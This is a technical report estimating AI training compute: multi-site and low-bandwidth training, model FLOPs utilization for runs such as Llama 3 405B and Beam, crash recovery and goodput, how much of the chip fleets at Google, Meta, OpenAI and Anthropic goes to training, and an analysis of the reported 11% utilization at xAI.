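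The gap is this large only for work that has to run as one job, mainly pretraining. Small experiments, inference and the answer-generating part of reinforcement learning divide easily among clusters. A company that uses most of its compute for these tasks loses much less by having its chips scattered. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the size of the largest cluster matters somewhat less.

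*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a system as one supercomputer only if it stands on a contiguous campus. By that definition, the leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. The performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, about equally from more chips and better chips. If that trend continued from March 2025, the leading system would have about 1 million H100e by December 2026, nearly twice what xAI's two Memphis sites held a year earlier and roughly 2.5% of the world's stock. This projection does not show that any developer has used that many chips in one job.

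A cluster of that size is still below the size at which communication is likely to limit a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with existing technology, runs of up to three months become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic. A million H100e at 35% of peak would do about a quarter of that in 90 days.

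### Training across several sites

Power is the main reason to spread a training run over several sites. Supplying several gigawatts to a single campus is hard, and in the United States requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts can take more than 55 months. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to extend training from one site to several campuses.

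Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, with 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre in the eastern United States and 10 gigawatts of power in total. The sites would use data parallelism to train a model with 72 trillion parameters:

1. The batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens, the estimated critical batch size for so much training text, and the sites would process it in about 4.8 seconds.
2. Gradients for 72 trillion parameters come to 144 TB in BF16. Over links of 6 petabits per second, they take about 190 milliseconds to send.
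3. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to cover the distance in fibre, which brings the exchange to roughly 220 milliseconds.
4. With no overlap at all, each step would therefore be less than 5% longer than on a single campus.

The links would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, yet Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Distance is a small problem because the batch is enormous, which makes each step long. The same link delay would slow training far more if a step took a tenth of a second.

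This example assumes that each site has solved its internal communication problems. The run would total 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, which is 2.5 times the limit in Epoch AI's own analysis of data movement. Both figures can be right, because the multi-site calculation covers the links between sites, while the data-movement analysis includes traffic inside and between chips. But the multi-site calculation alone doesn't prove that anyone could train such a model efficiently.

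Actual runs have been more modest. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI data centres in different regions for the same purpose. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it. More links mean more points of failure, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

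An owner with dedicated fibre between its sites can therefore train on a larger scale than its largest campus allows. The combined capacity of the linked sites, minus a few percent for exchanging data between them, is a better guide to the largest possible run.

### Training over slow links

Ordinary data parallelism is impractical without dedicated fibre. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit business internet connection would take just under a second to send the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model, so it would be far too slow for a modern model.

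DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, gets around this by exchanging data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method in which no site waits for the others. The method divides the parameters into 24 parts and sends one part per step in the background. For a 12-billion-parameter model, each step would send 1 GB instead of 24 GB, reducing the transfer time at 5 gigabits per second from 38 seconds to 1.6. The method is mainly meant to keep a run going when chips fail, but the lower traffic also suits sites that are far apart.

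In these tests, training on separate groups of chips produced models of about the same quality as ordinary data parallelism. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks with eight groups and 70.1 with data parallelism. On image tasks, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7, respectively. Quality also matched at 9 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons.

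Another experiment measured how much extra chips sped up training when they were available for only half of a run's arithmetic. Doubling the number of chips for that half would ideally cut training time to 0.75 of the original, and DiLoCo achieved this. Ordinary data parallelism took 1.02 times as long as it did without the extra chips, because the time spent setting them up and communicating with them cancelled the gain. DiLoCo also let two generations of Google's TPUs train one model together, even though the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest.

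Outside such benchmarks, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can provide that bandwidth, which is about a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's 23-site example.

The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. The trillion-token run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Supporters expect the method to work better as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, cites work in which DiLoCo sometimes beat ordinary data parallelism and did better with larger models, and Douillard and colleagues saw the same trend with size. But nobody has published a comparison at hundreds of billions of parameters, where a small loss of quality would matter most.

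The largest public test suggests otherwise. 0G, a company that promotes decentralized AI, reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over simulated 1-gigabit links. Training ran 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same links, but the model's loss was 7.7% higher. For comparison, 4-bit arithmetic raised loss by about 1% for Nvidia. The run lasted only 4,000 steps, and 0G calls it a proof of concept, so the gap might shrink with longer training or better settings.

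Slow links would matter most to groups that have no large cluster and want to pool chips over the internet. In a separate study, Epoch AI found that this kind of training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the scale of leading models. But it thought these groups were unlikely to gather that much compute before 2030, so a shortage of chips limits them more than the network does.

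## How much of the peak do training runs use?

Even on a well-connected cluster, large training runs usually get between a fifth and a half of their chips' 16-bit peak, and crashes take a further share. The standard measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which became common after Google used it for its PaLM language model in 2022. In terms of training speed, it is:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

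Developers often estimate the FLOP per token as 6 times the number of parameters that the token passes through.

The numerator includes only arithmetic that the model needs. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) point out in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that it excludes the extra work chips do when they recompute intermediate results to save memory.

### Working it out for Llama 3 405B

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good test case because Meta published most of the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 400 TFLOP/s per chip on 16,384 H100s in BF16. *Llama 3.1*, a set of notes on the model, reports 15.6 trillion training tokens.

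1. Each token takes 6 × 405 billion = 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP.
2. At 400 TFLOP/s, one chip processes about 165 tokens a second, and the cluster about 2.7 million.
3. The MFU is 400 ÷ 989, or 40%. Meta reports 41%, probably from unrounded figures.
4. The whole run takes 15.6 trillion × 2.43 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's total.
5. At 2.7 million tokens a second, that takes 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours.

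Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, 17% more than the rule of thumb implies. Part of the gap comes from interruptions, since Meta says useful training filled a little over 90% of the elapsed time. The rest may come from the rule of thumb itself. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10¹² per token, which is 9% more than the rule of thumb. If Meta counted the same way, the run needed about 28.7 million chip-hours of uninterrupted training, or 93% of the reported total. Over the reported chip-hours, the run averaged about 35% of the BF16 peak by the rule of thumb.

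### Published values

The highest published figures come from dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Google reported 46.2% of peak for PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. ByteDance reported 55.2% in 2024 for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 A100s, using its MegaScale training system. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% for Meta's first LLaMA model from its reported speed of 380 tokens a second per A100. *ALLaM* (2024), on a family of Arabic and English models, reports 135–167 TFLOP/s per A100, depending on the cluster and how the developers split the model.

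Most recent large models are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek measured 385 TFLOP/s per H800 for DeepSeek-V3. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's training software reached 858 TFLOP/s per B300 on a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The AI company Reflection used 6,144 GB300s to pretrain a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives that run's MFU as 21% in steady operation.

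| Run | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 46% | no FP8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 154 | 49% | no FP8 |
| MegaScale 175B | 12,288 A100 | 16-bit | 172 | 55% | no FP8 |
| ALLaM | up to 1,024 A100 | BF16 | 135–167 | 43–54% | no FP8 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 40% | 20% |
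| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 and BF16 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Olmo-core 1.2T | 512 B300 | MXFP8 and BF16 | 858 | 38% | 19% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | mostly BF16 | 473 | 21% | 10.5% |

The rows differ in model, cluster size and software, so they don't show how the chips would compare on the same job. The Olmo-core figure comes from a benchmark on 512 chips, while Beam's comes from a production run on 12 times as many. Still, each GB300 in the Beam run did only 18% more useful arithmetic than each H100 in the Llama run, even though a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

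The Beam figures are also roughly consistent with each other. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training on 23.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Reflection's average MFU of 18% and goodput of 77%, the run should have taken 20.2 days, close to the actual 21.9.

### Why chips fall short of the peak

Part of the gap between peak and achieved FLOP/s comes from the chip itself, because a data-sheet peak assumes a clock speed that the chip often can't hold under a heavy load. Pedersen and colleagues ran large BF16 multiplications on an H100 and saw its clock average 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz assumed in the 989 TFLOP/s peak. That limits the chip to about 74% of the peak, close to the 73% that SemiAnalysis measured. An MFU of 40% on an H100 is therefore a little over half of what the chip could sustain. Heat also has a small effect, and Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2%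 with the time of day. *LLMQ* (2025), on training with consumer hardware, reports that Nvidia's L40S reached about three-quarters of its advertised rate on a single large multiplication, while the RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its own.

The idle gaps in pipeline parallelism shrink when developers divide the batch into more microbatches, which pass through the stages one after another. With 8 stages and 8 microbatches, a pass takes 15 time slots, and each stage works in 8 of them, or 53% of the time. With 32 microbatches, each stage works in 32 of 39 slots, or 82%. On B200s, MFU varied by up to 3.1-fold between layouts, and Sarkar and colleagues found that the number of microbatches per stage explained nearly all of this variation. The benefit levelled off at around four microbatches per stage. DeepSeek's chips spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second step idle in pipeline gaps.

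Adding microbatches isn't always possible. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each group of chips processed half as many tokens per step, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. MFU fell further, to 38%, when Meta moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens.

Uneven work has a similar effect, because the whole job runs at the speed of its slowest part. The last pipeline stage also computes the loss, so Meta gave the first and last stages one layer fewer than the others. One slow chip can hold back thousands, and engineers often mistake it for a network problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts receive more tokens than others. Developers add a penalty to the loss to even out the load, but Tao and colleagues found that the part of the model that assigns tokens can learn to lower the penalty while the imbalance grows.

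Running communication at the same time as arithmetic, as DeepSeek did, works only if the two don't compete for the same parts of the chip. In the Beam run, a routine for normalizing numbers took up so many processor blocks that network transfers had to wait. Replacing it with a version that left blocks free cut the time per step by 10%. Tao and colleagues tried several ways of overlapping the two, and some slowed the arithmetic by more time than the overlap saved.

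A server's CPUs can also delay its AI chips. The CPUs read training text from storage, so Reflection's software fetches each batch while the chips work on earlier ones. The CPUs also run Python, which periodically pauses to clear unused memory. If servers pause at different times, each pause makes all the others wait, so Reflection made every server pause together, once every 50 steps.

### Crashes and goodput

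Crashes lower goodput, the share of scheduled time spent on progress that the job keeps. In nearly all large runs the chips work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop the whole job. Engineers then have to find the fault, replace the server, load the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the training steps done since it was saved.

During 54 days of Llama 3 405B pretraining, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Around 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated recovery handled all but three of the interruptions, and Meta kept effective training time above 90%.

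Beam did worse at first. Its job needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, about one every five hours on a much smaller cluster. Its goodput was 77.0%, so about 5 days produced nothing that the run kept:

- For 1.7 days, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.
- Restarting took a median of 9.7 minutes, or about 17 hours over 103 recoveries.
- The other 2.6 days or so must have gone on repeated steps and on outages much longer than the median.

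Reflection relaunched the job for the last 20% of the steps, with fixes to fault detection, alerts and the timing of checkpoints. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. If it had been 92.3% throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days.

Restarts also lower MFU. After a restart, the Beam job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before fully recovering. These slow recoveries are why MFU was 21% in steady operation but 18% averaged over all the steps the job ran. Reflection counts the slowdown in MFU, but another developer could reasonably count it in goodput, so it is safer to compare the product of MFU and goodput than either alone. For Beam, the computation that contributed to the final model was about 13% of what the chips could have done at their BF16 peak over the 21.9 days.

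Larger clusters fail more often. If failures per chip stayed at the rate Meta saw, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes, and restarts of 9.7 minutes would take about a third of the time even if no steps had to be repeated. Newer chips and better software could raise or lower that rate, but a job of that size has to keep running when some chips fail. Some developers keep spare chips for this reason. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for pretraining and gave the rest lower-priority work that it could interrupt, so the run used 6,144 of the 6,912 chips in its racks.

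Reinforcement learning tolerates failures better because the chips that generate answers don't work in lockstep with the chips that update the model. In Beam's reinforcement-learning run, only about 16% of failures hit the part that updates the model and forced a restart of the whole job. The others required repairs to one group of generating chips, where answers in progress had to start again.

### Matching an MFU to its peak

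An MFU is hard to interpret without knowing which peak is in its denominator. Beam's 21% is measured against 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak for a lower-power version of the B300. The same run at the same speed would have an MFU of 10.5% against that chip's FP8 peak, or 19% against the 2,500 TFLOP/s usually listed for the GB300 in BF16.

Multiplying an MFU based on BF16 by a total based on 8-bit peaks overstates a run's throughput. Beam's 6,144 GB300s come to about 15,500 H100e, with a combined 8-bit peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Applying Beam's BF16-based MFU of 21% to that peak gives 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 2.2 times the 2.9 × 10¹⁸ the run achieved. Half of a BF16-based MFU is roughly right for an H100e total. The correct figure for Beam is slightly below half because the H100e weight assumes the faster GB300 specification.

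*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) overstates H100 throughput when it estimates how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train a large model. It assumes an MFU of 55.2% for both the A100 and the H100, but uses the A100's 16-bit peak and the H100's FP8 peak. The resulting 1,104 TFLOP/s per H100 is almost three times what Meta or DeepSeek got from the same generation of chip. At Llama 3's rate, the study's lowest estimate of about 350 H100s for 150 days would be closer to 1,000 H100s for the same period.

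Training in FP8 makes it harder to choose which peak to measure utilization against. Tao and colleagues use the BF16 peak even for their 8-bit runs, and warn that the results are not utilization of the FP8 peak. This makes their runs easy to compare with older ones, but an 8-bit run could in principle exceed 100%. Using the peak of the format in use instead halves DeepSeek-V3's figure to about 19%, although the model's training speed is the same. Reporting achieved TFLOP/s per chip avoids the problem because it doesn't require choosing a peak.

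The numerator also depends on which operations the count includes. DeepSeek's figure is 39% if the count includes only the half of the attention matrix that a language model needs, since each token draws only on earlier ones. It is 44% if the count includes the whole matrix, as it does in some training software.

Even with the peak for the right number format, using a typical MFU, such as the 30–50% that Epoch AI assumes for large runs, can overstate a run's compute. At the BF16 peak of Beam's chips, an MFU of 40% over 21.9 days would give 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ implied by the model's size and training data. Even 30% would give more than twice the implied figure.

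### Checking reported values against the hardware

Training software usually calculates MFU from a formula for the model's arithmetic, and the formula can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues built a check that doesn't require any details of the model. Nvidia's chips record the fraction of clock cycles in which their matrix units are active. The check multiplies this fraction by the clock speed, as a share of its maximum, to estimate how much of the peak the chip used. If the units are active in half the cycles and the clock runs at 74% of its maximum, the result is 37%.

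The researchers compared this hardware measurement with the MFU that software reported for 608 training jobs, which one of Nvidia's research groups ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The average was 25.0% by the hardware and 25.1% by the software, but the two figures for an individual job differed by 6 percentage points on average. By examining the largest differences, the researchers found two errors in the software's formulas.

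In the clearest case, a job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54.27%, seemingly one of the best in the fleet, but the hardware reading was 25.58%. The formula ignored that the model compressed its data before sending it to the experts, so it counted about three times the actual number of operations. Correcting the count reduced MFU to 18.45%. In the second case, a model had several kinds of layer, but the software treated them all as the same kind and reported 24.51% when the hardware reading was 15.56%. Excluding the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation between reported MFU and the hardware reading from 0.53 to 0.78.

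The hardware reading can't replace MFU because it includes arithmetic that doesn't advance the model, such as padding and recomputed results. A training run for an image and video model on 256 GB200s had a reported MFU of 26%, while the hardware reading was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the gap to recomputation, and counting it in the formula raised the calculated figure to 33%. But by the definition Sarkar and colleagues use, 26% was the correct MFU, and the 8-point difference was work the chips did to save memory.

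These jobs are also more representative of ordinary performance than the figures developers choose to publish. Nvidia's review of a group of its internal clusters found an average training MFU of about 20%, below the 35–50% it considers healthy, though only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU. The number of chips a job used was a poor predictor of its MFU. Among the 608 jobs, those on 1,024 chips averaged 35.0% and those on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. A fleet-wide figure, such as the 11% reported at xAI, isn't comparable with the MFU of one run.

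### When a low MFU isn't waste

For a given model on given chips, a lower MFU means a longer run. Some of that extra time is waste. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s whose utilization rose 2.5-fold after someone turned off a debugging option that had been left on. Software changes also nearly tripled the MFU of the Ascend run.

MFU is a less fair comparison between different models. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model adds parameters but almost no arithmetic per token. Tao and colleagues explain that many of the overheads grow with the total number of parameters, because the chips must store all of them, exchange their gradients and update them. Each step therefore takes longer while the numerator of MFU stays almost the same. In their early tests, throughput fell as they added experts.

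Extra experts can be worth the slowdown. Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model that 256 B200s could train in 20 days, predicting each model's loss with a formula fitted to smaller runs and its MFU with a simulation. The candidate with the lowest predicted loss had an MFU of only 12.4%. A denser candidate had an MFU of 19.5% and would have done about 58% more useful arithmetic in the same time, but its predicted loss was higher.

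For a fixed amount of model arithmetic, the formula always predicted the lowest loss for the sparsest model it covered, but for a fixed amount of chip time, the predicted best model was less sparse because very sparse models used the chips too inefficiently. These predictions extrapolate about 150-fold beyond the largest run the researchers used to fit the formula. The researchers trained several of the candidates, with up to 250 billion total parameters each, and the measured losses also changed order when they compared models by chip time instead of model arithmetic.

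This complicates comparisons between owners. If two labs have equal chip stocks, and one trains dense models at 40% of peak while the other trains sparse models at 20%, the first gets twice as much model arithmetic, but the second may get the better model.

Longer sequences also lower reported MFU. When Reflection trained Beam further between pretraining and reinforcement learning, MFU fell to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of the drop may come from Reflection's formula, which leaves out the core arithmetic of attention. That arithmetic was only about 2% of the total in pretraining but takes a larger share when sequences are long.

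Reinforcement learning lowers utilization most, because generating text is limited by memory. Reflection's run used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating answers for every chip updating the model. So only 16–20% of the chips did updates, the part of the work that resembles pretraining. If those chips had matched pretraining's 21% utilization, the updates would have used about 4% of the whole job's BF16 peak. The real figure was probably lower, because the chips also recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Reflection could have raised this figure by moving chips from generation to updates, but the updates would then have run short of answers to learn from.

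## How much of an installed fleet is running, and how much of it trains models?

Utilization figures such as MFU describe only the chips inside a training job. An owner's other chips may be awaiting installation, serving users' requests, selecting ads, running small experiments or rented to another company. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI lab could use about a third of the computing power Google had bought by the end of 2025, and that the lab used only part of that third for training.

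### From sale to first use

A chip enters Epoch AI's totals when its maker books the sale, which happens after delivery but often before the chip is running. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the first recipient may be a server manufacturer, which still has to build the server and send it to a data centre for installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, once said installation took it about three months, and by late 2025 had cut that to weeks. New products can take much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after buyers received the servers.

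Detailed evidence on these delays is scarce, so Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value, and calculates:

Share running = computing power owned one delay ago ÷ computing power owned now

Google's stock grew from about 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e during 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, a one-quarter installation delay would leave 72% of it running at the end of the year. Epoch AI's full model gives 69% for Google, with a 90% interval of 55–88%, and 74% for Meta. In this calculation, the share running depends on growth as well as installation time. If two companies both take three months to install chips, the one whose stock is growing faster has a smaller share running, and a company that stopped buying would soon have nearly all of its chips running.

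Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did recently, 59% of it is running. Applying the typical delay of one year to every chip would give 38%. A backlog also can't keep growing indefinitely, because buyers who can't install their chips eventually stop ordering more. Strong sales therefore suggest that installation had roughly kept up until then.

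### What satellite images show

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how many chips the site can run. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. In theory, these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

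The method gave a much lower figure than xAI's for Colossus 2, the company's newer site in Memphis. xAI claimed a gigawatt there in January 2026, but Epoch AI's satellite analysis found about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI concluded that the site still had only its first 110,000 Blackwell chips. With their share of servers and networking, these would draw about 230 megawatts, or 320 including cooling and electrical losses, which fits the satellite estimate. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, later reported 1.0 gigawatt as of 31 March, but its share prospectus attributes about that much to Colossus 1 and 2 together.

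A finished data centre with working cooling can still be short of chips, and SemiAnalysis warns of a lag between a data centre becoming operational and its GPUs doing so. Cooling capacity therefore gives an upper limit on the chips in use. Owners' announcements often describe a later stage of construction.

### Running chips below full power

When a site's power supply is fixed, its owner may get more from many slightly slower chips than from fewer chips at full speed. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* how Meta made this choice for a 150-megawatt data centre. The table gives their projections for pretraining relative to the H100.

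| Chip and power limit | Chips that fit | Speed per chip | Speed of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 108,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200, 1,200 W | 74,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GB200, 960 W | 86,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Cutting a GB200's power by a fifth slows it by only about 4%, because chips in a training job spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network, and lower power doesn't lengthen those waits. Memory bandwidth stays constant down to about 1,000 watts but is 15% lower at 800 watts. Network limits restricted Meta to about 83,000 chips. After measuring the chips' power use, its engineers raised the power limit to 1,020 watts per chip, which made them 2–3% faster.

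A power cap therefore makes a small difference to a FLOP/s total, but it can make a chip count inferred from electricity too low. Epoch AI's standard figure is about 2.1 kilowatts per GB200, including its share of the power used by other equipment. Dividing Meta's 150 megawatts by that figure gives about 72,000 chips, 13% fewer than Meta installed.

Ardestani and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of the power also goes unused because Meta's racks are spread unevenly over the site's main switchboards. They found that 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kilowatts to spare, while more than half had at least 160. All the chips in a training job keep pace with the slowest, so the switchboard with the least power to spare sets the power limit for the whole job.

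Even a chip drawing close to full power isn't necessarily training. Chips in a large job pause their calculations at the same moments to exchange data, and the sudden drops in power demand can endanger the electricity grid. Meta fills these pauses with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per chip and slow training by less than 3%. The dummy calculations run on the matrix units, so a power meter or a counter of active units would count them as useful work.

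### Owners and users

The next loss comes from dividing the running chips among a company's businesses. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025:

| H100e | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Available to the AI lab | 1.58 million | 0.89 million |
| Lab's share of what the company bought | 32% | 39% |

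The last step, estimating Google DeepMind's share, is the least certain. Some of the half of Google's machine-learning compute that serves its cloud business counts as DeepMind's, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the running fleet. SemiAnalysis reportedly put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and internal use, because internal use also includes consumer products.

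Meta's AI lab competes for chips mainly with the recommender system that picks posts and advertisements. Analysts on a mid-2025 podcast guessed that the recommender system used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the chips Meta added that year went to the lab. Epoch AI uses a median of about half, with an interval from 33% to 80%, and says the basis is rough.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the reverse case, since they use a great deal of compute and own almost none. Epoch AI estimates the compute available to five leading developers at the end of 2025:

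| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Meta's figure includes about 90,000 H100e that it may have rented from cloud companies. Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold.

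The OpenAI row is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based 1.74 million. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI sent to its investors, and a rival has reasons to skew such a number. Anthropic also spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, though by the power estimate it had about three-quarters as much capacity. Its capacity may have arrived late in the year, or its Google and Amazon chips may have been cheaper. Epoch AI's estimate of 470,000 H100e at an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, gives the figure some independent support.

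Epoch AI counts a chip as available if a developer can call on it, and doesn't model how often it is busy. Perhaps 10% of Anthropic's capacity runs its models for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not be able to move them to research. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models because OpenAI neither pays for them nor controls them, though they could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total.

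### Inference, experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, with research taking a larger share in 2024. Half of the end-2025 fleet would be roughly 900,000 H100e. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Both companies have since gained many more paying customers, so these proportions may not have held in 2026.

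The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Most of these experiments are smaller runs that test an idea, a data mix or a setting before the developer commits to a large run.

Meta's published training runs show how small a part of a fleet can go to training large models. In late 2024 the company built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the next year, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. *The yield rate of large training clusters*, a post by the AI infrastructure company Ceramic AI, estimates that Llama 3 405B should have taken about 65 days on 16,000 chips. It estimates about 62 days on 32,000 chips for Behemoth, if that model was trained on as much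 text as the smaller Llama 4 model Scout. Together the two runs would have used about 3 million chip-days, which a fleet of 350,000 H100s, the number Ceramic AI assumes Meta had, could supply in less than nine days.

A comment in the online discussion *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* reaches a similar result from prices. It assumes a typical large cluster in early 2024 had 20,000 H100s and a typical run lasted four months. At $2 per chip-hour, such a run would cost about $120 million. Reported training budgets were around $3 billion, so smaller experiments must have used most of the money.

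Experiments are useful because they show a developer what to train. But a final run usually gets a few percent of a large company's chips, so multiplying the whole fleet's FLOP by a good MFU is a poor guide to the size of its next model. The past shares can change. A developer can pause its experiments for two months and put those chips into one run if they are in the same cluster, but taking chips away from paying customers is harder.

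### The 11% figure at xAI

The best-known claim about wasted AI chips concerns xAI. In April 2026, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described a memo in which Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president, called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months. The Information then reported that xAI, which had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had an MFU of around 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo.

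MFU compares a model's necessary arithmetic with the data-sheet peak, so a chip can be busy all day at 11%. Many readers nonetheless took xAI's figure to mean that 89% of its chips sat idle. *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, an article by Mujtaba on the hardware site Wccftech, equated it with about 60,000 working GPUs. Meta reached 40% with Llama 3, so xAI was getting a little over a quarter as much useful arithmetic from each unit of peak and could gain at most a factor of three or four by catching up.

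The number of chips in the headline is also doubtful. Epoch AI counted about 340,000 GPUs at xAI's two Memphis sites at the end of 2025, equivalent to 554,000 H100s. Mujtaba's 550,000 appears to be that H100-equivalent total, mistaken for a number of chips. The article describes all the chips as H100s and H200s, but about 140,000 of the 340,000 were Blackwells. Another 110,000 Blackwells were running by April 2026, bringing the total to 450,000 chips, which is closer to The Information's figure.

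It isn't public which jobs the 11% covers or which peak xAI divided by, and the right comparison depends on both:

| If the 11% is | The nearest published figure is |
|---|---|
| one pretraining run, against the 16-bit peak | Beam, 21% |
| one pretraining run, against the 8-bit peak | Beam, 10.5%; DeepSeek-V3, 19% |
| an average over all training jobs | one group of Nvidia's internal clusters, about 20% |
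| an average over the whole fleet, idle chips included | none |

If xAI measured a mixture-of-experts run against the 8-bit peak, its result was about the same as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but only a little over half of the 20% that Ceramic AI considers normal for such runs. If it measured against the 16-bit peak, its result was about half of Reflection's. A fleet-wide average would not show how much of the shortfall came from idle chips, because a fleet that runs every chip at 11% has the same average as one that runs half of them at 22% with the rest switched off.

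Nicolls presumably knew which measure the memo used and still thought the result embarrassing, which counts against the most innocent reading. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, but also that most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting above 40%. The Information's explanation is that training is "bursty", with researchers using many chips at once, then fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next. That pattern would lower an average over time, but not the MFU of a running job.

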